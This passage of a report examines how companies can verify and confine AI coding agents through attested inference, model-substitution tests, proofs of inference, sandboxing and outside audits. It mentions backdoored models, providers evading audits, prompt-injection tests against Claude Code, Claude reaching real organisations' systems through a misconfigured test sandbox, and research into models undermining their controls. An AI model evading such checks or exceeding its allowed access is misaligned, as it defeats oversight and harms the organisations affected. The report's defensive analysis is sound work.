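The best-known working design is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* gives its five requirements:

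- Stateless computation means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees are ones that the technology imposes, so they don't depend on staff following a policy.
- No privileged runtime access means that Apple's engineers have no special login for reading data while the system runs, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability means that an attacker can't single out one user's requests without attacking the whole system.
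- Verifiable transparency lets outsiders check that the software they examined is the software that handles requests.

Apple publishes the software image of every production release and records it in an append-only log. A user's device sends data only to a server that can attest to running a listed image, so Apple can't quietly switch to an unlisted image.

Non-targetability is the requirement most relevant to fingerprinting. A server can't treat a flagged user worse if it can't identify who sent the request. PCC requests pass through a relay that another company runs, which hides the user's network address from Apple. A coding agent's vendor would find this harder to copy, since it normally needs to know which account to bill.

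PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple facilities, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple no longer controls every part there, so users have to trust more companies' hardware.

Apple also paid for a conventional audit, in which it says an independent auditor examined its controls over the system that provisions PCC machines. This is a sensible addition because a server's attestation can't show whether somebody tampered with the process that gave the server its identity.

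### What AI vendors offer in late 2026

Developers can already buy attested inference (inference is running a trained model), mostly for open-weight models. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* advertises coding models from families including DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and says that customers can check each response against an attestation report and a signed receipt. A company can also rent protected machines and run a model on them itself. In June 2026, Google Cloud began previewing such machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

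The slowdown is modest. Google calls it minimal, while a July 2026 test on an older NVIDIA GPU, the H100, found that the first word of a reply took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. Computing directly on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the chip, but *OpenPcc* (2026) cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, a rate at which a 500-token answer would take over 40 minutes.

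Google's Private AI Compute serves the company's consumer products. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory for it in September. Unlike Apple's stateless design, this requires storing information about users. *OpenPcc* calls the privacy assurances of Google's system difficult to verify.

Anthropic is less far along. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the technology as something the company is researching and building, partly to protect its model weights from theft. Claude Code, Codex, Grok Build and Cursor don't seem to run on any attested service that an ordinary customer can check. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027.

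One obstacle is that Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Song says the GPU attestation developed so far doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium. Anthropic would have to route attested requests to machines that support attestation or wait until the other chips support it too.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. *Is private inference real yet?*, which rates several providers, found in May 2026 that all the Phala models offered through a service called RedPill started from development images that gave the operator remote login. The login was part of the measured software, so the attestation was accurate, and no check by the client could have fixed the problem. NEAR AI got a better rating because it records each software change publicly, and the client used in the assessment won't connect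 after a change until someone has reviewed it.

Auditors therefore still have to read the attested software, which has all the difficulties of reading a client. The measurement also has to cover the model's weights and any settings that change what the server does. Otherwise the vendor could replace the model or send a remote setting while *M* stayed the same. Even a complete measurement would identify which model is running without revealing whether that model has a backdoor.

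On the other hand, attestation would expose some hidden practices. A vendor that wanted to detect resellers inside the protected server would have to put the detection rule in software that reviewers could examine, which would be more transparent than using an unexplained apostrophe as a marker.

Data can also leak outside the protected machine. A coding agent's request may pass through a gateway that checks the account, and the agent may send telemetry elsewhere or call a web search service. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) suggests a chain in which each verified machine verifies the next. The chain fails to protect the prompt if even one unverified machine receives it in readable form.

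Finally, customers have to trust the chip maker, because whoever controls its signing keys could vouch for a fake server. Google now lets some customers have Intel verify their attestations instead. This makes them less dependent on Google, but if the server uses an Intel processor, Intel is vouching for its own product.

Researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which place a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys used to sign attestations, so an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected. TEE.fail worked against recent Intel and AMD servers and could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. StackWarp, which followed in January 2026, targeted AMD processors and required control of the host machine but no physical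 tampering.

Manufacturers often exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the H100. This is a serious gap when the customer distrusts the vendor, because the vendor or its cloud provider has physical access to the servers. Attestation protects much better against a curious employee or a remote intruder than against a company willing to tamper with its own servers. Fixing a flaw also doesn't protect prompts that customers sent before anyone reported it.

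### Testing which model answers

A customer can test for model substitution without the vendor's help. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a good test should rarely flag an honest vendor, rarely miss a dishonest one, and keep working when the vendor tries to defeat it.

Honest providers make the first requirement difficult, because they run the same model with different settings. One may use a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, while another adds its own system prompt. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for this. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer is:

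*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √*V*

Here *s* is the surprise of each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. *H* is the average surprise expected at that point under that model, and *V* is the total expected variance. A typical answer scores near 0. The auditor finds the single temperature that best centres the scores of the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

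If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 honest answers would produce about 0.3 scores that high on average. If a provider secretly sent 10% of requests to another model, about 20 of the 200 answers would come from that model, and some of those should stand out. In practice, the auditor sets the alarm threshold by simulating many honest configurations.

The researchers tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints, the addresses where companies serve a model. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The table below shows the chance of catching a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests under each provider's default settings.

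| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The second row matters most to anyone relying on a clean result. The test never detected that substitute at 10%, even with 400 requests, although it often detected the same model when another provider served it.

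The audit takes less than 16 cents in charges and a few minutes of GPU time, so it is cheap enough to repeat. Honest providers sometimes fail it, so a single failure should be followed by more testing before anyone accuses the provider. A provider could also evade the audit by recognising the test prompts, answering those honestly and cheating on the rest.

The larger limitation is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish for Claude. Customers of closed models have to judge from the visible output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes verifying a model's identity from summaries of its reasoning, and warns that tests based only on behaviour or style are often only weakly robust to realistic substitutions.

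### Proving that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, and checking it doesn't require trusting a chip maker. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of model weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

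*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main technique, sumcheck. Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a sum of many products. Sumcheck checks a claimed sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the prover supplies a simple polynomial and the verifier tests it at a random point.

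A false answer is very unlikely to pass the check. For example, two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the verifier picks one of about 2^124 points at random, the chance that the polynomials agree there is at most about 3/2^124.

Producing the proof is the slow part because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that repeating this for each token of a 2,000-token answer would have taken about 18 days. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once.

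Anthropic released FlashProve, a system for checking the vendor's calculation, in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another and compares it with FlashProve. Song's FlashProve-Next checks only a random sample of the calculation.

| System | Largest test considered here | Reported speed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second on one H100, in batches | Tested on 1,024-token windows; doesn't check random sampling |
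| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | Not zero-knowledge, so unsuitable for secret weights |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, for a proof with 153 samples | 450 seconds on one GPU | Accepts a large share of bad computation by default |

Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process the prompt, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Sable's own inference and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

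Coding agents make unusually large requests. Pye found that most of Claude Code's were 200 to 300 KB, or roughly 50,000 to 75,000 tokens at four bytes per token. Even if Sable's cost grew only in proportion to length, proving a 50,000-token request would cost about 78 cents, and one task can involve dozens of requests. A request of that size is also three times as long as the longest text on which Solberg tested the system.

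A proof applies to an exact calculation, so FlashProve and Sable replace the usual floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. This changes the model slightly. The most likely next token matches the original model's 86.3% of the time in Sable's version and a little over 90% of the time in FlashProve's. A vendor would have to serve the whole-number version to prove its answers, and customers would need to know how much quality it loses.

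FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking samples of the ordinary calculation, allowing a margin for rounding. By default, it guarantees detection only if at least half the computation is bad. With *k* random samples, a vendor that corrupts half the work escapes with probability (1/2)^*k*. With 105 samples, that probability is 2^−105, so a vendor making 2^64 attempts would have about a 2^−41 chance of escaping at least once. The full scheme samples three parts of the process, for a total of 315 samples. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the resources for the proof.

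Much faster methods offer a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports recording the whole calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove it for the same model. The faster method relies on an assumption about how distinguishable different models' internal values are.

If every customer checked against the same public commitment, a vendor could not secretly give a flagged user a different model. It could still refuse or delay the request. A proof also doesn't protect privacy, since a server can save the prompt, show it to an employee and still prove that the answer is correct.

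### Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware

A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines can answer most of these questions directly. It decides what to log and who can read the logs. It can calculate the checksum of the weights, keep them unchanged for as long as it likes, and give all its developers the same model.

The hardware required depends heavily on the model. Solberg ran an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B on a single GPU at about 25 tokens per second for one user. The weights alone take about 32 GB. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Llama 4 Maverick would need about 200 GB before counting memory for the developer's text. That requires at least three 96 GB cards. The most capable closed models aren't available to download.

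*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a choice between using a weaker local model and sending private data to someone else. Its protocol aims to let a client run the model on an outside server without revealing the prompt, and to check the result. Renting an attested machine is a more established compromise, but it requires trusting the chip.

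A company that runs the model on its own hardware can use tests that need access to the weights, but owning the hardware doesn't show whether the weights contain a backdoor. The company also needs to check the coding client and the software that runs the model. A client built like Grok Build could keep uploading whole projects even when the model runs locally.

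## How far does isolation reduce the need for trust?

A company that can't prove its coding agent is trustworthy can still limit the harm it could do. An agent can't leak server keys if it runs on a machine that has none, whether the threat is a backdoored model, a dishonest vendor or an ordinary mistake. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic applies this reasoning to its own products. Training and system prompts can influence what a model does but can't guarantee it, so the hard limits have to come from the environment.

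Isolation makes the auditor's job much smaller, because the auditor can check which files, network addresses and credentials the agent can reach instead of looking for one trigger among a million combinations. The company still has to trust the operating system, container or proxy that enforces the limits, but it can usually get those from someone other than the agent's vendor.

### Files, networks, machines and credentials

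File limits stop a program from reading or changing anything outside chosen folders. The operating system enforces them on the program and on any others that program starts.

A network allowlist names the hosts that a program may contact and blocks the rest. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs each command in a network namespace, the feature that McCanna used to record traffic. The namespace's only outside connection is to a proxy that checks hostnames. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it checks the data's destination but not its contents. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leak.

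A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own kernel, while containers normally share the host's. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation it recommends.

Willison (2026) and others have built sandboxes that use a proxy to keep credentials entirely outside. In Deno Sandbox, a hosted product that Willison described in February, the code inside has only a placeholder for the secret key. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to approved hosts.

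The agent can still use a key that it can't see. With access to a cloud account, it could delete a server without learning the password, so the key should also have narrow permissions. Short lifetimes help if a credential leaks. wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* describes a Cloudflare design in which the sandbox holds only short-lived tokens and a proxy keeps the real credentials. The Cursor attacker started with credentials from a store of sessions mostly from 2025. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by then.

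All these limits work only if somebody sets them up correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. A company should therefore test its sandbox by trying, from inside it, to read a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address.

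### What three coding agents confine by default

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes* describe sandboxes similar to Claude Code's. The settings below are from October 2026 for Claude Code, June for Codex and November for Cursor.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes | Yes, for commands that can work in it |
| What it confines | Shell commands and programs they start | Commands and programs they start | Terminal commands and programs they start |
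| Where commands can write | Project and a temporary folder | Project and temporary folders, but not Git's own data | Project and temporary folders, except some protected files |
| Network for commands | No hosts until the user or a classifier approves them | Off | About 100 built-in domains |
| Who enforces the limits | The operating system | The operating system | The operating system |

Codex has the strictest defaults of the three. Cursor's list of domains conveniently covers most places developers download packages from, but it also includes `github.com` and everything under `googleapis.com`, which Google uses for cloud storage and many other services. A company that used the same list to confine a whole client would probably have let through the uploads that Grok Build sent directly to Google.

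Reading is much less restricted than writing. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer by default, including files containing credentials. Cursor also lets its agent read files outside the project without asking, although it added a stricter option in October.

Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Administrators can prevent this with `failIfUnavailable`, and they can stop the agent from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. A company that relies on the sandbox should change both settings.

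None of the three sandboxes confines the client. In Claude Code, the tools that read and edit files, the tool that fetches web pages, and local add-on servers all run outside the sandbox. The operating system enforces the limits on a sandboxed command, but the client controls which commands run in the sandbox. This arrangement is reasonable protection against a mistake by the model, but a company that distrusts the client needs a boundary that the client doesn't control.

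### Why keeping the agent outside doesn't confine it

In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three versions of what they call an external sandbox. The agent stays on the developer's machine and runs its commands in a separate environment. LangChain's *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* calls this "sandbox as tool", as opposed to putting the agent in the sandbox. The design keeps the agent's API keys away from the code it runs and makes the agent easier to update.

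OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends a similar division. The software that calls the model, handles approvals and keeps the audit log runs on trusted infrastructure, and the sandbox gets only the files and narrow credentials that a job needs.

The client still has to be trusted because the design protects the machine from the commands but not from the client, which keeps whatever access it had before. Grok Build's client packed and uploaded projects without any request from the model, so running its commands elsewhere would not have prevented the uploads.

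| Problem | Only commands inside | Whole client inside |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests a command that deletes other projects | Prevented | Prevented |
| The client reads the developer's server keys | Not prevented | Prevented, if the keys are outside |
| The client uploads the current project to its vendor | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| The agent writes code with a hidden flaw | Not prevented | Not prevented |

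A developer can also confine the client by running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is still a beta preview. The extra code in the altered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace ran when the editor loaded the extension, so a sandbox for shell commands would not have covered it. In a container with a strict allowlist, the code could have collected far less and could not have reached the attacker's server.

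Running the client inside the isolated environment exposes its login credentials to other code there. OpenAI warns that if a developer turns off Codex's sandbox in a development container, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials. Docker avoids this for Cursor's command-line agent by intercepting the sign-in exchange, so the host keeps the credentials and the sandbox never stores them.

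### An agent with one repository and one address

Suppose a company runs Claude Code in a virtual machine that contains one repository and no credentials except a key for the model service. The firewall allows connections only to `api.anthropic.com`. The agent then can't read the developer's other projects, browser data or server keys, and it can't contact any other server.

It can still send Anthropic:

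- every file in the repository, including those that have nothing to do with the task
- the project's Git history, with any passwords that developers have since deleted
- the output of its commands, such as a test log containing customer data
- traits of the virtual machine, such as its username and system version
- signals hidden in ordinary requests, which an allowlist can't distinguish from the rest

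Anthropic says that isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model. Confining Grok Build in the same way and allowing only `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com` would have blocked the uploads to Google, but the 152,102-byte bundle would still have reached xAI. Isolation would have greatly helped the user whose entire home directory became a "project", because the agent could have uploaded only one repository.

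Isolation can also make fingerprinting less reliable. Virtual machines and containers often use UTC rather than the developer's local time, so Claude Code's marker might have missed a user in Shanghai. It would still have checked the name of any custom gateway.

The larger danger may come after the session ends. The agent's code leaves the sandbox when a developer runs it, when an automated system builds it and when the company installs it on a production server. The environments where this happens may have access the agent never had. A production server, for example, may hold the customer database. According to Docker, an agent in a Docker sandbox edits the developer's real working files by default, so the changes appear on the host immediately.

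All three vendors block commands from changing some files that other programs load automatically, such as certain Git settings. They can't protect the application code in the same way because the agent's job is to change it. The company can have the agent work on a separate copy, review the changes, and run the first build on a machine without secrets. But a reviewer would then have to spot any deliberate flaw, which is hard to do by reading code.

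### Asking a cloud model without showing it the code

The project itself is the main thing left to protect. One way to protect it is to have a small local model do the work and ask a stronger cloud model for advice, but the questions may reveal private code.

In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a local model to reveal less private code when it asks a cloud model for help. For example, it might describe a cache key that belongs to one user but collides with another customer's, instead of quoting the company's function names. The cloud model receives only the question and a fixed set of instructions.

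They built the training data in three steps:

1. They collected questions that the local model, Qwen3.5-9B, had asked during successful repairs.
2. A second model rewrote each question, replacing private names with descriptions.
3. They restored the repair to the moment of the question and continued it with the expert's answer to the new version. They kept the rewrite only if it revealed fewer private names and the repaired program passed its tests.

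They measured disclosure in two ways. One counts the private names in a question, meaning identifiers, file names and paths that the local model has read and that aren't on a list of public names. The other counts distinct sequences of five tokens copied from the source code. A copied line of 12 tokens contains eight such sequences, so a score of 8 corresponds to roughly one copied line.

The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The expert was DeepSeek-V3.2 except in the last row.

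| Setup | Problems solved | Attempts that asked the expert | Private names per question | Copied sequences per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 25.3% | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| Free to ask | 24.6% | 4.8% | 4.42 | 8.4 |
| Told to protect privacy | 23.8% | 1.4% | 4.64 | 9.5 |
| Software replaces private names | 25.0% | 4.6% | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Trained to ask discreetly | 37.6% | 7.4% | 1.20 | 5.9 |
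| Same, with Claude Opus 4.8 as expert | 40.6% | 7.6% | 2.31 | 4.8 |

Telling the model to protect privacy made it ask fewer questions, but each one revealed slightly more. Jiang and colleagues call this "privacy by silence". Anyone who measured only the total amount of leaked data would have thought the instruction worked.

The trained model's questions contained 3.7 times fewer private names than the untrained model's. Its success rate was also higher, but most of that gain came from training it on successful repairs. The trained model solved 36.2% of the problems without an expert, and DeepSeek's advice added only 1.4 percentage points.

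Testing each rewrite was essential. Without it, even with Opus as the expert, the model revealed only 1.60 names per question but solved just 22.4% of the problems, fewer than the untrained model solved alone.

The measures cover only literal copying. A question about colliding cache keys still reveals that the product has several customers and a caching bug. SWE-bench also uses public projects, which the expert may have seen in training, so vague questions might work less well for private code. Finally, the study assumes that the local agent is trustworthy and the cloud provider is merely curious, but a malicious agent could leak code by putting it in the question.

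### The costs of isolation

Some ordinary tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker is incompatible with it, most database drivers can't connect, and Git on macOS can't reach a server over SSH. A developer can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the developer's full access. A team that exempts every inconvenient tool may end up with little isolation.

The alternative is to ask the developer to approve each risky action, but people often approve dangerous ones. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 1,053 paid testers used the agent, and each session included one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

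Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six of the commands it missed, so 110, or about one in ten, would have passed both checks. These are Anthropic's own figures, and testers may be less careful than people working on their own machines, but the decline over a session is plausible.

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of Claude Code in auto mode, in which none of 720 attempts to get malicious instructions to it through outside content succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different kind of attack that worked about 80% of the time, and recommended running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox.

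Isolation can reduce the number of permission prompts a developer has to answer, as well as the damage from a wrong answer. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. At that rate, 50 prompts in a session would drop to eight, few enough that the developer might read them.

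## Who could carry out an audit, and what access would they need?

Isolation limits what a coding agent can reach, but it doesn't show what the vendor does with the data it receives. Outsiders working with their own copies of the programs exposed Claude Code's marker and Grok Build's uploads. To find out how Anthropic used the marker, or whether xAI really deleted the uploaded projects, an auditor would need access to the companies' servers, records and staff.

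| Auditor | Usual access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | The client, its traffic and the model's answers | High, though the vendor can close the researcher's account | Nearly complete |
| Business customer | The same, plus its own logs and anything its contract allows | Fairly high, but it may depend on the product | Often limited by confidentiality terms |
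| Certification firm | Policies, staff interviews and samples of internal records | The vendor chooses and pays it | Usually only to customers who promise confidentiality |
| Evaluator inside the company | Internal models and tools, sometimes source code | The vendor grants the access and can end it | Its own report, after redactions |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of the vendor, but with interests of its own | Broad, but it may prefer secrecy |

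Auditors with more access are generally less free to describe what they see. Government inspectors can also have mixed motives. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, has acknowledged that it sometimes keeps software flaws secret for its own use.

Certification firms mostly check procedures. In a SOC 2 report, which many software vendors provide, an accounting firm describes its tests of whether the vendor followed its own security controls. The firm might check that a manager approved each employee's access to stored prompts, but it would have no reason to examine the apostrophes in those prompts.

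### The UK's Huawei centre

The most complete precedent for inspecting a distrusted supplier is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. It opened in November 2010 to examine the equipment that Huawei, a Chinese company, sold to British telecoms networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, had the final say over what it examined.

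The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* gives the centre's headcount as 39. Permanent staff had to pass the same security vetting as members of the intelligence services. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board hired Ernst & Young to check each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The 2020 audit found fairly small problems, such as Huawei delivering six of nine hardware requests late. The auditors did not assess the centre's technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately.

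The centre's engineers had Huawei's source code but struggled to show that British networks were running that code. According to the board's 2018 report, quoted by Commsrisk, the NCSC wanted every product to have a reproducible build so that the centre could check this. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met the NCSC's standard for linking source to product in eight builds. It promised to do so for all official releases of the network products it sold in the UK from that December.

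The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions became less favourable over time. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* said the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security, but its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance". Besides the problem with builds, Huawei had too little control over security-critical software from other companies, according to Capacity Media. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* says the board still gave only limited assurance in 2020, although the centre's skills had improved.

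Li and Soo report that the 2019 review attributed the defects to poor engineering and ruled out state interference as the cause. None of the findings amounted to a Chinese backdoor. But poor engineering makes an audit less reliable. If a company can't reproduce its own builds, an inspector can't easily tell a malicious difference from a careless one.

The inspections made the equipment safer. The centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment in 2019, and Huawei had fixed them all by the end of 2020. Even so, the board saw "no overall improvement" that year in the quality of Huawei's software. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from the UK's 5G networks by 2027, after the NCSC concluded that new US sanctions would make it harder to provide enough assurance about some products.

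A centre like the Huawei one would have to work much faster to audit coding agents. The Huawei centre produced 30 reports in 2020. At last spring's rate, Claude Code would go through about 435 version numbers a year, so 30 reports on one version each would cover roughly 7% of them. The Huawei centre also examined equipment installed in Britain, whereas a coding agent's model and stored data are on the vendor's servers.

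### Oracle's review of TikTok

TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered the US government a plan that also covered servers. Oracle, an American software company, would store US users' data, inspect TikTok's source code, compile the app and send it to the app stores. If Oracle built the app from code it had reviewed, it would avoid the Huawei centre's difficulty in matching reviewed code to the finished software.

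Oracle began its review in 2022, but TikTok had far too much code to read. The US Justice Department told a court in 2024 that the code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated the review would take three years. At 500 lines an hour, the rate used earlier for coding clients, reading all of it would take one person four million hours, or about 2,000 years of full-time work. Oracle would have had to rely heavily on automated tools, and TikTok would have kept changing the code in the meantime.

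The government rejected the plan, partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor TikTok's compliance. Congress then passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban on the app, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

Oracle's independence was questionable too. It earned money from hosting TikTok's data, and in January 2026 it took a 15% stake in the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the US. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the AI companies they evaluate.

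### What a review of documents can show

Anyone can audit a vendor's promises without special access. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) scored five coding assistants on their privacy policies, business contracts, technical documentation and outside evidence such as certifications. The documents dated from mid-2025.

Each assistant received 0, 1 or 2 on each of 14 criteria, grouped into three categories. A legal expert and a data protection officer weighted the categories at 42.5% for technical safeguards, 32.5% for data governance and legal compliance, and 25% for transparency and user control. The final score out of 100 is the weighted average of the category scores.

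| Assistant | Score | A notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 89.25 | Strong in all three categories |
| Anthropic Claude | 81.88 | The only one that asked all users to opt in before training on their data |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.75 | Nearly perfect legal policies on paper |
| Amazon Q Developer | 72.38 | Weaker than the top two on transparency and user control |
| OpenAI's GPT models | 68 | A court order to retain data contradicted its promises of deletion |

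The two decimal places make the ranking look more precise than it is. The four transparency criteria share 25 points, so moving up one step on one of them adds about 3.1 points, which is the gap between Claude and Copilot. Interpreting one ambiguous sentence differently could have tied the two.

The more useful result is that four of the five vendors left it to users to keep passwords and keys out of their prompts. The Cursor attack a year later showed the danger of this weakness.

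A review of documents can find missing or contradictory promises, but it can't show that the vendor keeps its promises. AL-Maamari did not test the programs or read their code. The study didn't include xAI, but xAI's promise that Grok Build sent nothing from a user's codebase to its servers would have scored very well, whether or not it was true.

Policies also change. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would ask consumers for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions, with the switch already set to "on". So Claude would probably no longer get the same credit for consent.

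### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators much deeper access. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

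Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this work includes testing models, their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and their safeguards. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

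OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on requests for more access and that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce accepts no payment for the work.
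- METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. That rule would be especially awkward for an auditor looking for an undisclosed practice, because the employee who knows about it may not be on the list.

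These agreements probably wouldn't uncover something like Claude Code's marker. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing the initial focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". That doesn't include the client on a customer's machine or the data it collects. OpenAI does give assessors source code where an evaluation needs it, so it could extend this access to clients. METR's role at Anthropic covers the company's risks, incidents and practices, which is broad enough to include a hidden marker if METR considered it a safety matter. But METR specialises in the behaviour and abilities of models, not in telemetry.

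METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also shows how redactions can weaken a public audit. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

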